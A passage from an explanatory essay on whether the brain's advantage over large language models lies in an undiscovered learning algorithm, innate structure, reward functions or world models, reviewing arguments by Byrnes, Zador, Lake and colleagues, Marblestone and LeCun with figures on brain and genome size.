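# Does human intelligence depend on learning algorithms that machine learning lacks?

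## The question, and the facts about brains and AI models it rests on

People learn from far less material than AI systems do, and researchers disagree about why. A person becomes a fluent reader and capable reasoner after encountering a tiny fraction of the text that developers use to train a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Yet LLMs now outscore most people on many hard tests. In *The New Associationism*, a philosophical paper on what AI can teach psychologists about human learning, Rothschild (2026) notes that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, using algorithms with no known counterpart in biology, but still solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and beat people at chess and Go.

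Some researchers conclude that the brain has a better learning algorithm, meaning the rule by which a system changes itself in response to experience. Others credit the brain's architecture, the fixed arrangement of parts and connections within which learning takes place. If either group is right, more computing power alone may never give AI human intelligence. Some opponents think the brain learns in much the same way as an AI model and owes its advantage to scale. Others think AI can do without the brain's methods. The dispute affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work.

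The puzzle is older than today's LLMs. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) describes a system for answering questions about pictures that was trained on more than ten million pairs of questions and answers. A child would have to ask a question every second for months to hear as many answers, and most of what a child sees has no label.

### Three separate claims

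Arguments about the brain's superiority often run quickly from biology to a forecast. They pass through three claims on the way:

1. The brain learns by different algorithms from those of current AI.
2. AI must use the brain's algorithms, or something close to them, to reach AGI.
3. Researchers will need a long time to find those algorithms.

A person can accept that the brain learns differently and still deny that AI has to copy it. Aircraft, for example, fly without flapping their wings. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, took this view in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), where he described AI research as "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. Zador rejects the comparison with aircraft because a plane, though it flies faster and carries more than a bird, cannot dive into water for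 a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. In his view, "general" intelligence is a narrow set of human capacities, and only a machine structured like the brain will match them.

Someone can also think that AI must find the brain's algorithms and still expect AGI fairly soon. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, calls LLMs the wrong class of algorithm. To count as AGI for him, a system would have to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help, and he expects that LLMs will never do this. But he guesses that AGI will arrive in "probably 5–25 years", though he says nobody really knows. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, AI that outperforms people in essentially every domain.

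So a brain-based argument that AGI is far off needs all three claims. If AGI can be reached another way, its date doesn't depend on how long neuroscientists take to work out the cortex. The claims also need different evidence. Experiments on neurons give evidence about how the brain learns, but not about whether AI has to learn that way, which depends on what other methods turn out to achieve. Almost the only evidence about how long the search will take is its history, which can be read in opposite ways. Byrnes notes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to discover how the cortex learns, and have failed. He takes this as a sign that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered, but someone else could take it as a reason to expect several more decades of failure. LLMs might do the research themselves and find the missing algorithm, but Byrnes doubts it. He expects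 them to be useful tools in the search, as earlier software was.

This question is separate from whether minds do something no computer could do. If they did, a better learning algorithm would not help, since a computer can run any algorithm. The parties here mostly agree that minds do no such thing, or assume so for the sake of argument. Carlsmith (2020) begins *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* by granting that a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle perform any cognitive task the brain can. Byrnes reasons that because people do these things, some algorithm can.

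### How developers build an LLM

An LLM is an artificial neural network, a large mathematical function made of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. According to Zador, a network of N units that all connect to one another has about N² weights, plus one threshold per unit, so a thousand units give about a million adjustable numbers. The weights store everything the network learns. Engineers choose the architecture before training, and training doesn't change it.

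Training begins with random weights, so the network can do nothing useful at first. The developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They feed the network a stretch of text, and it gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its error (the "loss") is −ln p. A probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30, 0.12 gives 2.12, and 1 gives zero. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over all the text. The text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. Rothschild therefore treats prediction training as a form of supervised learning, in which a system improves by comparing its outputs with correct ones. It is also imitation learning, since the network comes to reproduce what people have written.

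The hard part of training a neural network is working out which weights to change, and by how much. Early networks avoided this problem because they had few layers. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron adjusted its weights according to whether its predictions were right, but when there are several layers of units between input and output, it is unclear which weights caused a mistake. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the error to compute how much each weight contributed to it. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues published an influential paper on training networks this way in 1986. According to Quanta Magazine, the idea did not come directly from neuroscience.

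A chain with two weights shows the method. An input of 1 passes through weight a = 0.5 and then weight b = 2, which gives an output of 1. If the correct output is 2, this is 1 too low. A small increase in b raises the output by half as much, because the signal arriving at b is 0.5. A small increase in a raises the output by twice as much, because b doubles the signal it receives. Each correction is the error times the weight's influence on the output times a small step size, here 0.1. So b rises by 0.05 to 2.05, a rises by 0.2 to 0.7, and the output moves from 1 to about 1.44. Training an LLM repeats this many times for billions of weights. The correction to a depends on the value of b, and in a deep network the correction to an early weight depends on all the weights between it and the output. It is far from obvious how a living neuron could get that information.

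Prediction training produces a model that continues text. To make it answer questions, developers usually train it in two more stages. The first uses examples of good answers, which is imitation again. The second is reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes and needs no examples of the right behaviour. For instance, the model might write many attempts at a mathematics problem while a program checks the final answers. For tasks without a checkable answer, a second model trained on people's preferences can score the attempts. Training then makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more probable, and backpropagation again computes the change to each weight. A model can therefore learn methods that no text in its training data demonstrated.

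Then the developers stop changing the weights and release the model. The model can still use new information. If a user pastes in the rules of an unfamiliar game, for example, it may play by them. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lasts only while the rules remain in the input, and it does not change the weights. Some products save notes and insert them into later conversations, but this also changes only the input. Brains have no such division between training and use. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that pathways between neurons grow stronger with use and weaker without it, and neuroscientists still think that changes of this kind account for much of what people learn throughout life.

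### The brain in figures

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, its signalling cells. That figure comes from a 2009 study in which researchers counted cells from four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024) re-examined the study in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. Because the sample was so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he could find used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference, but few arguments about AI depend on it.

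Only 12 to 16 billion of these neurons are in the cortex, according to the review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which handles most of perception, language and planning. Most of the remaining neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps coordinate movement.

Synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, are harder to count. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published estimates, including 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) for the whole brain from a standard textbook and 1.5 × 10¹⁴ for the cortex alone from another source. Estimates of synapses per neuron range from 1,000 to 30,000. Nowinski multiplies that number by the number of neurons and halves the result, because two neurons share each synapse. For 86 billion neurons, this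 gives between 4 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ synapses. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, with the caveat that synapse counts are much less precise than neuron counts. The common round figure of 10¹⁴ could therefore be ten times too low.

Learning changes both the synapses in a brain and the weights in an artificial neural network. GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion weights, and the brain has several hundred times as many synapses. But the biological and artificial units are not alike. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to reproduce the complexity of one biological neuron.

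Eighteen years of upbringing last about 570 million seconds. Even if we round this up to a billion seconds, which is just under 32 years, a person has about 100,000 synapses for every second of experience.

The last figure is the size of the genome, which both sides of the dispute use. Human DNA has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of the genetic code. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to a limit of about one gigabyte, then estimates the size of a full wiring diagram of the brain. Picking out one target neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹), so specifying 10¹⁴ connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or roughly 460,000 gigabytes. The genome is about half a million times too small to hold this diagram, even if every letter of it described the brain. The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast,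 has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and a list of its connections would fit in a few kilobytes.

The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than the finished wiring. Similarly, the program that defines and trains an LLM is tiny compared with the resulting weights. Byrnes infers from the small genome that the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple, and therefore feasible to discover. Zador infers that evolution has compressed a lot of useful structure into the genome, and that this structure lets animals learn fast. A gigabyte could hold a simple learning algorithm, a lot of useful structure, or some of both, so the genome's size alone doesn't settle what the rules contain.

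Zador also concludes that comparing only a child's experience with an AI model's training data leaves out part of the brain's preparation. Evolution shaped the genome for hundreds of millions of years before the child began to learn, whereas training a network from random weights has to make up for both evolution and childhood.

### The label and the four positions

The phrase "human brain exceptionalism" comes from a critic of the idea, Jacob Cannell, who forecasts AI progress by comparing the computation in brains with the computation in AI training. In a 2022 forum discussion of his forecast, he listed it among the things that could prove him wrong, then argued against it. He used the phrase fairly narrowly, to mean that the human brain has some special architecture that other brains lack. He granted that AI software was still behind the software of brains in general, but thought the gap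 was closing.

The phrase, when shortened to "brain exceptionalism", can cover the broader view that the brain's advantage over AI lies in its learning algorithms or architecture, not in raw computing power. The word "human" fits that view poorly, because Byrnes stresses how little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

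There are four positions on the question. Byrnes holds that the cortex runs a fairly simple, general learning algorithm that nobody has found and that LLMs do not have. Zador and others emphasize the innate structure, built-in rewards, and world models that the brain brings to learning, rather than its learning rule. World models predict how situations unfold and how actions change them. Cannell holds that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with more capacity and a longer period of learning, and that AI will match it with comparable amounts of computation and some better algorithms. Others agree with Naselaris that AI works very differently from the brain, and they hold that it can reach general intelligence without learning as the brain does.

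## The view that the cortex runs a learning algorithm nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, who holds this view, trained as a physicist and now works on AI safety as a research fellow at Astera. He hopes that nobody finds the cortex's algorithm soon, because he expects the resulting AI to be dangerous. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* starts from four premises:

1. The cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across its whole surface, and it starts from random settings.
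2. The recipe for the brain has to fit in a small genome, so it must be fairly simple.
3. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
4. The same brain design, with no further changes, went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Evolution could not have prepared anyone's brain for rocket engineering, which has no obvious connection with life on the African savannah, so the brain must contain something that can master subjects it did not evolve for. According to the first premise, that ability is in the cortex, and the other two premises limit how complicated it can be. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that LLMs don't have it. He thinks AI developers make up for its absence with huge amounts of computing power and laborious engineering.

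"Random settings" means the cortex begins without knowledge, like an untrained neural network, and has to learn from experience. Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers of different neuron types. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that learned to see, talk and do science, but the existing simulations are rudimentary.

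This shows that nobody understands the cortex, but not that its algorithm is new to AI researchers. One critic in the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that living neurons cannot carry out backpropagation in its usual form, so a familiar algorithm might be hard to recognize in brain tissue. He cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already discovered much about how the cortex works. Another critic argued that even a perfect simulation would look unimpressive until someone had raised it, since a human brain needs years of upbringing before it can reason well. Byrnes accepted that a simulation would need a suitable environment, but he thinks today's cortical models are too crude to do anything impressive in any environment.

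### How uniform is the cortex?

The first premise goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, who proposed in 1978 that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation. On this hypothesis, one area handles vision and another hearing because they receive different signals.

Experiments on ferrets provide some of the best support for this view. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes travelled to the part of the brain that normally receives sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use it to see. Similarly, in people who lose their sight early in life, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. In both cases, a part of the cortex learned to do something it had not evolved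 to do.

But the cortex varies from area to area. Early in the twentieth century, anatomists divided it into dozens of areas whose layers looked different under a microscope. The main motor area has hardly any of the fourth layer, which receives most sensory signals in other areas. In monkeys and people, the main visual area has roughly twice as many neurons beneath each patch of surface as most of the cortex. In the rewired ferrets, the auditory cortex cells that came to respond to sight were arranged less neatly than the cells in a normal visual cortex, so the area had kept some of its original character.

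These differences don't refute a common algorithm. Engineers use backpropagation to train networks of many shapes, and the brain could run one learning rule with different settings in different places. Byrnes says that the areas end up with different kinds of models, such as models of bodily sensations in one area and of movements in another, and his "more or less" allows for variation. It is still unclear how much the settings contribute. If evolution tuned each area for its task, some of the speed of human learning comes from that tuning rather than from the shared rule.

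Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, that would not show that its learning rule is undiscovered. A typical LLM is also a stack of nearly identical blocks that starts with random weights. The ferret experiments are good evidence that the cortex is a general-purpose learner, but they are also consistent with the view that AI already has a comparable learner.

What machine learning lacks might also lie outside the cortex. A commenter who had built models of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, thought the cortex builds a large predictive model, roughly as an LLM does. He expected the important gaps to come from the deeper structures, in which case engineers could add the missing parts to an LLM. Byrnes agrees that the cortex works with these structures, but he thinks AI researchers already know the methods the structures contribute, such as learning to predict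 rewards, and use them where they help.

### Simple things can be hard to find

Even if the core of intelligence is simple, it may be hard to find. A program of just 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text, is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, or roughly 10³⁰¹, which is far too many to try. Researchers have to understand the problem well enough to know where to look, and they can't infer from the program's length how hard that will be.

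Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated the essay with Byrnes, made this point about LLMs. He thought a guide of about thirty pages could explain their core, even though they took many years of research to develop. He also suspected that the brain's algorithm is a good deal more complex than an LLM's.

A commenter noted that the genome has plenty of room for, say, twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover. Byrnes told another critic that the genome's size was not his strongest argument, and he puts more weight on the evidence that the cortex is uniform and learns from scratch. He also thinks AI can ignore much of what the genome specifies, such as which muscles to contract when vomiting.

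There is some reason to expect several innovations instead of one. Evolution works by small steps, and each step normally has to be useful on its own to spread, so a brain with only some of the innovations should already have been useful. Engineers who copy a finished brain might not see such gradual gains. One commenter compared them to people copying a steam engine piece by piece, who may get no motion until they add the last piece, even though the engine's inventors began with cruder machines that worked.

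### "Someone would have found it"

One objection to this view is that if such a powerful algorithm existed and were simple, someone would have found it by now, since AI companies have billions of dollars to spend and a strong reason to look. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to advance fairly continuously. Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely depend on a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier.

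He offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which is thickest nearer the hands. These are weak comparisons, since few people were trying hard to improve suitcases. His mathematical examples are better. A million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, remains unclaimed, and if someone does find a proof, it may be elegant. He also mentions the study of cause and effect, which confused statisticians for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

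These examples make it plausible that a simple idea could escape a long search, but they don't make it probable that the cortex's learning algorithm is such an idea. They also give us less reason to expect that someone will find the algorithm soon just because it is simple.

Greenblatt raised what he thought was a stronger version of the objection, which is that researchers should have worse versions of the algorithm before anyone has the complete one. Those versions should be useful for something, especially if researchers combine them with LLMs or run them on far more hardware than the final version would need, so people would see the new kind of AI coming. Byrnes replied that hardly anyone would notice a partial version because LLMs already do so much. He thought it would not do impressive things beyond the abilities of LLMs until it was nearly finished.

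This could be true, but it makes the theory hard to check. If Byrnes is right, the research should look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, but it should also look unimpressive if there is no such algorithm. The lack of good results from brain-inspired models is therefore weak evidence either way.

Both sides can cite deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, as a precedent. Byrnes notes that it was a backwater as recently as 2012, which shows that a neglected approach can take over the field within a few years. But its learning algorithm, backpropagation, had been well known since 1986. The main change by 2012 was that researchers had more data and faster chips, which suggests that a breakthrough can come from giving an old algorithm enough resources.

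### What the chimpanzee comparison shows

People and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six or seven million years ago. Their genomes differ at roughly 35 million single letters. That is almost nine megabytes at two bits per letter, which is enough space to encode a new algorithm, but most of the differences have little or no effect. Six million years is also a short time to evolve a complicated new mechanism for thinking. Evolution more likely modified a brain that already worked.

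A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If the algorithm stayed the same while the brain grew, it is much older than humanity. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that even rat brains might contain all the fundamental insights. To scale up brains, evolution had to provide extra blood vessels and guard against brain cancer, whereas an AI researcher could scale up a program by changing one number and buying more chips.

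Byrnes can accept all this, because he never claims that the algorithm is unique to people. A shared algorithm would support his view in one respect, since it would have to scale very well to produce both rat and human intelligence. But chimpanzees would then have the core of intelligence too, and they have not invented farming, so human achievements would also require something else, such as more neurons, language or a long childhood. People who attribute the brain's advantage to scale argue much the same. Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives no reason to think that LLMs use a worse algorithm than apes do.

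Farming and rockets are also poor measures of what one brain can do. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time nobody farmed. Each generation learned from the last, and the great inventions came late, when many more people could contribute. Another commenter doubted that a few modern humans living among chimpanzees could quickly build anything like modern society. The brain's design made these inventions possible, but people also needed knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations.

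### The company test

To explain what LLMs lack, Byrnes uses the example of an AI building a billion-dollar company without human help. He compares current AI to a world in which people could do narrow parts of running a business but needed angels to assign the tasks and keep the project on course. Real people can do all of this without outside help.

A critic called this an insane standard because very few people could pass it. Byrnes answered that he meant it as an example of something AI could not yet do, not as a definition of AGI. He chose it for readers who look at an exam full of PhD-level questions and wonder what an AI that answers them all would still be unable to do.

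The example is meant to show that a person can work out how to do an unfamiliar job. Someone who wants to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot gets better with a few hours of practice, and nobody has to redesign their brain. People who open a restaurant also learn the business as they go. Byrnes thinks that AI developers with the same goal would collect emails and files from successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for training. Human restaurateurs don't need to do either. Greenblatt doubted that the difference matters much, provided that AI systems can do this preparation themselves quickly and cheaply. After all, people also prepare for work by going to school. Byrnes replied that this preparation is often slow or expensive for AI, and sometimes impossible because the data don't exist.

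The company test is a good measure of practical independence, but it is less useful for finding out why an AI fails. One commenter observed that Elon Musk could not have built a billion-dollar company at the age of five, and that he needed more knowledge to do it later, not a new kind of brain. An LLM might fail because it lacks knowledge, because it loses track of a long project, or because its weights stop changing after training. Only some of these faults would require an undiscovered algorithm to fix. A pass would be more informative than a failure, since it would refute Byrnes's claim that LLMs can never do such things.

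### Imitating people and starting from nothing

Byrnes traces the difference to imitation, which gives LLMs their abilities quickly but, he thinks, also naturally limits them to what people already know. He prefers to compare the brain to AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games to copy. At first it played at random, and within days it was better than any person. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to improve from a similarly weak start and to continue past the human level.

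People learn from one another, so he has to explain why this isn't imitation. Suppose Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand. She will probably ask him what he means, whereas an LLM in training just becomes more likely to produce Bob's words in Bob's situation. Alice may also learn to predict what Bob would say, but unlike an LLM, she does not automatically say what she predicts. Greenblatt thought this underestimated LLMs, because training on random collections of computer code improves their work in many other settings, which simple repetition would not do.

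Byrnes's best example is Nicaraguan Sign Language. In the 1970s and 1980s, deaf children in Nicaragua came together in new schools without a shared sign language, and they created one with its own grammar. Byrnes argues that an LLM trained on text without grammar would not invent a grammar. A critic mentioned a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel in which AI agents in a simulated world developed a simple language to cooperate. Byrnes replied that the experiment did not affect his point because those agents were not LLMs and did not learn by imitation.

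Like AlphaZero, the agents were artificial neural networks trained by backpropagation. AlphaZero and LLMs differ mainly in what they are rewarded for in training and where their data come from, and much less in the rule that changes their weights. AlphaZero's success is therefore a good reason to think that AI needs more than imitation, but it gives little reason to think that AI needs a learning rule nobody has found.

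AlphaZero had advantages that are rare outside games. It could play millions of games, each taking little time or money, and the rules always determined who had won. Someone who starts a company gets one slow and expensive attempt, and may not know for years whether an early decision was a mistake. People still learn in such conditions. If the cortex runs an undiscovered learning algorithm, that algorithm may explain this ability, but the comparison with AlphaZero can't show how it works.

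### What Byrnes has written in 2026

LLM developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning as well as imitation, which could undermine Byrnes's argument. In a mid-2026 post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he replies that reinforcement learning plays a large role but imitation plays a much larger one.

His main reason is that reinforcement learning provides much less information than training on text prediction. When a model is trained to predict text, it can learn from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may generate thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning took up half of an LLM's training computation, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information.

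He illustrates this with a made-up task in which an untrained network has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of succeeding. Imitation raises the chance to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning then raises it to nine in ten. Each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, so imitation contributes about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. Byrnes admits that the last 10 bits make the difference between a useless product and a useful one.

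The experimental evidence is mixed. In a 2025 experiment that Byrnes cites, Yue and colleagues found that models without reinforcement learning could usually solve the same problems as models with it, given enough attempts, sometimes as many as a thousand. Liu and colleagues reported the same year that reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that the original model could not, however many times it tried. Byrnes doubts that this shows a new ability. A model that gets each step of a twenty-step problem right 10 per cent of the time will solve the problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the figure to 95 per cent, the model will succeed about 36 per cent of the time, though it could already do every step before training. He warns that all these experiments used older, openly available models, so the results may not apply to the best current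 ones.

A more basic problem with counting bits, which a commenter on the post pointed out, is that some bits matter far more than others. A model's ability to reason is worth more than knowing which pastry a certain bakery is famous for. The problem is especially awkward for Byrnes because he thinks the core of intelligence is simple. If an LLM's weights held 100 gigabytes of information, 0.01 per cent would be 10 megabytes, which is ample space for a simple algorithm. So reinforcement learning could in principle give an LLM the missing core while adding very little information. When a commenter suggested something like this in 2025, Byrnes replied that human researchers, not blind searches, had designed every large-scale learning algorithm in AI so far. That is a fair point about AI's history, but evolution found the brain's algorithm by blind search.

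Byrnes is also not persuaded that new mathematical results from LLMs show the missing ability. One such result is on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand the solution using concepts they already had. He contrasts this with the 200 years in which people built up modern number theory, and with AlphaZero, which built its own understanding of Go. A commenter objected that most human discoveries also rearrange familiar ideas. Byrnes thinks this is true of small advances, but that enough of them add up to something an earlier mathematician could not have understood. By this standard, an LLM would have to keep building on its own discoveries until it had created a new field.

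His view has hardly changed, although he has revised some of the wording. In 2025 he wrote that the power of LLMs came "almost entirely" from imitation, and now he says "mostly". He also regrets using the word "plateau" in an earlier essay. He now says that LLMs may keep improving at many things while always lacking a certain human ability to figure things out, especially over long periods. He compares them to chess programs, which get better every year but which nobody expects to do anything except play chess.

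Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to turn this into predictions about what LLMs will and won't do. He is confident that they will never wipe out humanity and then invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy. He leans towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity even if they didn't have to survive afterwards. LLMs could become much more capable without contradicting either prediction.

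## The view that the difference lies in innate structure, reward and world models

Unlike Byrnes, some researchers think the brain's learning rule may be fairly ordinary. They attribute the difference between human and machine intelligence to the wiring a brain has at birth, the rewards that direct its learning, or the kind of model it builds of the world. They disagree on most other points, including how much of this AI developers would have to copy.

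### Wiring that comes from the genome

Zador doubts that learning explains most of what animals do. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, so neither has had time to learn much. Even elaborate behaviour can be inherited. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

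He explains the advantage with two imaginary species. One performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, while its competitor starts at 50 per cent and takes a month to learn the rest. If the adults do equally well, the first species will win, because more of its young survive and they breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it makes the adults better, for instance where conditions change too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

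Inheritance can also make learning faster. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory and navigation, begin to fire at particular places, forming a map. The tendency to make maps is innate, but each rat learns what its maps contain. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces at first sight, though they still have to learn to tell individuals apart. Zador thinks the brain's language areas may give children a similar start in learning language.

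The genome is too small to hold a full wiring diagram of the brain. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suspects that it is an advantage. Wiring rules that must serve many brain areas can't depend on the details of one task, so they should also suit tasks that never arose during evolution. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, which suggests that ours could have evolved to be larger. This is weak evidence, since most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences.

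*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), which Zador co-wrote, reports a more direct test. The researchers used a small neural network as an artificial genome. It received labels for two units in a larger network and produced the weight of the connection between them. Even when this genome was thousands of times smaller than the full list of weights, some of the networks it produced worked almost as well without training as ordinary networks do after training. On harder problems, they also adapted better to new tasks. A small genome can therefore encode a lot of ability. But the researchers still had to train networks to find out what the genome should contain, much as real genomes evolved through selection among countless animals.

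The argument is harder to apply to what people do better than other animals. Zador himself calls humans an outlier because we spend so long learning, and nobody inherits knowledge of algebra. Innate wiring could explain why children learn to see and talk so quickly, but it can help with newer skills such as algebra only indirectly, by supplying abilities that later learning builds on.

### Objects, people and causes

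In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) describe what some of those abilities might be. They call them "start-up software" but take no position on whether babies are born with them. They consider it important that children have these abilities long before encountering a new game or alphabet.

One such ability is intuitive physics. By the age of two months, infants expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other. Lake and colleagues favour the idea that the mind runs rough simulations, like the physics engine in a video game. Someone looking at a tower of wooden blocks can imagine whether it will fall, and what would happen if a person bumped the table or glued two blocks together. A system that only recognizes patterns might need new training for each question. PhysNet, a neural network built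 by Facebook researchers in 2016, learned to judge whether towers of two to four blocks would fall, and it matched people on pictures of real towers. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes, and it learned only that task.

People reason about each other in a similar way. Suppose Ann walks towards a box and Ben blocks her path. Ben seems to be hindering her, but if the box contains something dangerous that Ann doesn't know about, he is protecting her. A list of visual cues would need another exception for each such case. Lake and colleagues think people assume that others choose efficient ways to reach their goals, given what they believe, and work backwards from the actions to the goals and beliefs. This makes it easier to learn by watching. A newcomer to the video game Frostbite who sees an expert avoid the birds can infer that birds are dangerous without losing a life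 to one.

On this view, learning means building causal models, which represent what causes what and can serve many purposes. Someone who understands the video game Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, or beat a friend by only a few points to avoid embarrassing them. The game-playing networks of 2016 had to be retrained for a new goal. People also build new concepts from familiar parts. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar letter, they can recognize it in other people's handwriting, divide it into pen strokes and invent more letters in the same style.

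Some of these examples are out of date. LLMs accept new goals in plain words, so the complaint about Frostbite no longer applies to AI in general. A reviewer of the paper had objected that people bring years of relevant experience to a new game, whereas the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. But LLMs also bring prior knowledge to a new task. If prior knowledge is what matters, and it doesn't have to be innate, training on a huge body of text might supply much of it.

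Researchers still disagree about whether the difference lies in innate structure, reward and world models. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 workshop about what neuroscience can offer AI. It says that LLMs seem to have an internal model of the world, but that not everyone accepts this. It also leaves open whether AI should begin with built-in concepts of space, time, quantity and relations.

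### Rewards that train the cortex

Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs the science organization Convergent Research, thinks AI researchers have neglected the brain's cost functions. The first stage of an LLM's training uses only one cost function (also called a loss), the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that the brain has many cost functions, which differ between areas and change as a child develops.

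They argued that even a very powerful general learner would not otherwise learn the right things in the right order. For example, a baby's brain might first find faces with a crude built-in test, such as two dots above a line, and then use those faces to learn about expressions. Similarly, a duckling memorizes what its parent looks like, which gives it a target to follow while it learns skills such as foraging.

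In December 2025, Marblestone explained a newer version to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. It relies on a theory by Byrnes, who divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, and a "Steering Subsystem" of older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain innate reactions. The theory is meant to explain how evolved rewards can apply to things that were not present during evolution. For instance, people shudder when someone tells them there is a spider on their back, though no gene encodes the word "spider".

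According to the theory, the older regions have their own simple visual system and trigger a flinch when something small and dark rushes towards the body. Neurons in a learning area such as the amygdala then learn to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the brain just before it. Their inputs include the cortex's concept of a spider, which a picture, a word or a memory can activate, so any of these can come to trigger the prediction. The older regions can then use the prediction as part of the reward. The genome has to specify only a crude detector and a place to learn the prediction. Marblestone thinks the desire for approval from important people could develop in the same way.

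Patel observed that this would help explain how a small genome can do so much, because a thousand reward functions might take only a thousand lines of code. Marblestone also cites recent surveys of cells in the mouse brain, which found far more varied and unusual cell types in the older regions than in the cortex. Different cell types carry different molecules on their surfaces, which would let the genome specify which neurons should connect. So evolution seems to have put a lot of detailed design into the older regions. But those regions also control hunger, body temperature and hormones, so the variety of their cells doesn't show that innate rewards make people intelligent.

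But Byrnes himself concludes from the theory that the older regions mainly determine what people want, not how capable they are. Marblestone partly agrees. He notes that babies may need eye contact and social instincts to learn a language, but LLMs learned language without them. He calls his emphasis on cost functions a hunch. To test it, he wants researchers to map all the connections in a mouse brain and in the older regions of a human brain, which he thinks would cost hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

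### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI needs to learn from different data with a different objective. InformatiqueNews' *AMI Labs mise sur les World Models et récolte 1 milliard* reports that he starts from the claim that a child of eighteen months understands gravity and cause and effect before mastering language. He thinks text contains too little of this knowledge. He thinks video contains more, but that a model trained to predict every pixel will fail because much of what happens in a video, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable.

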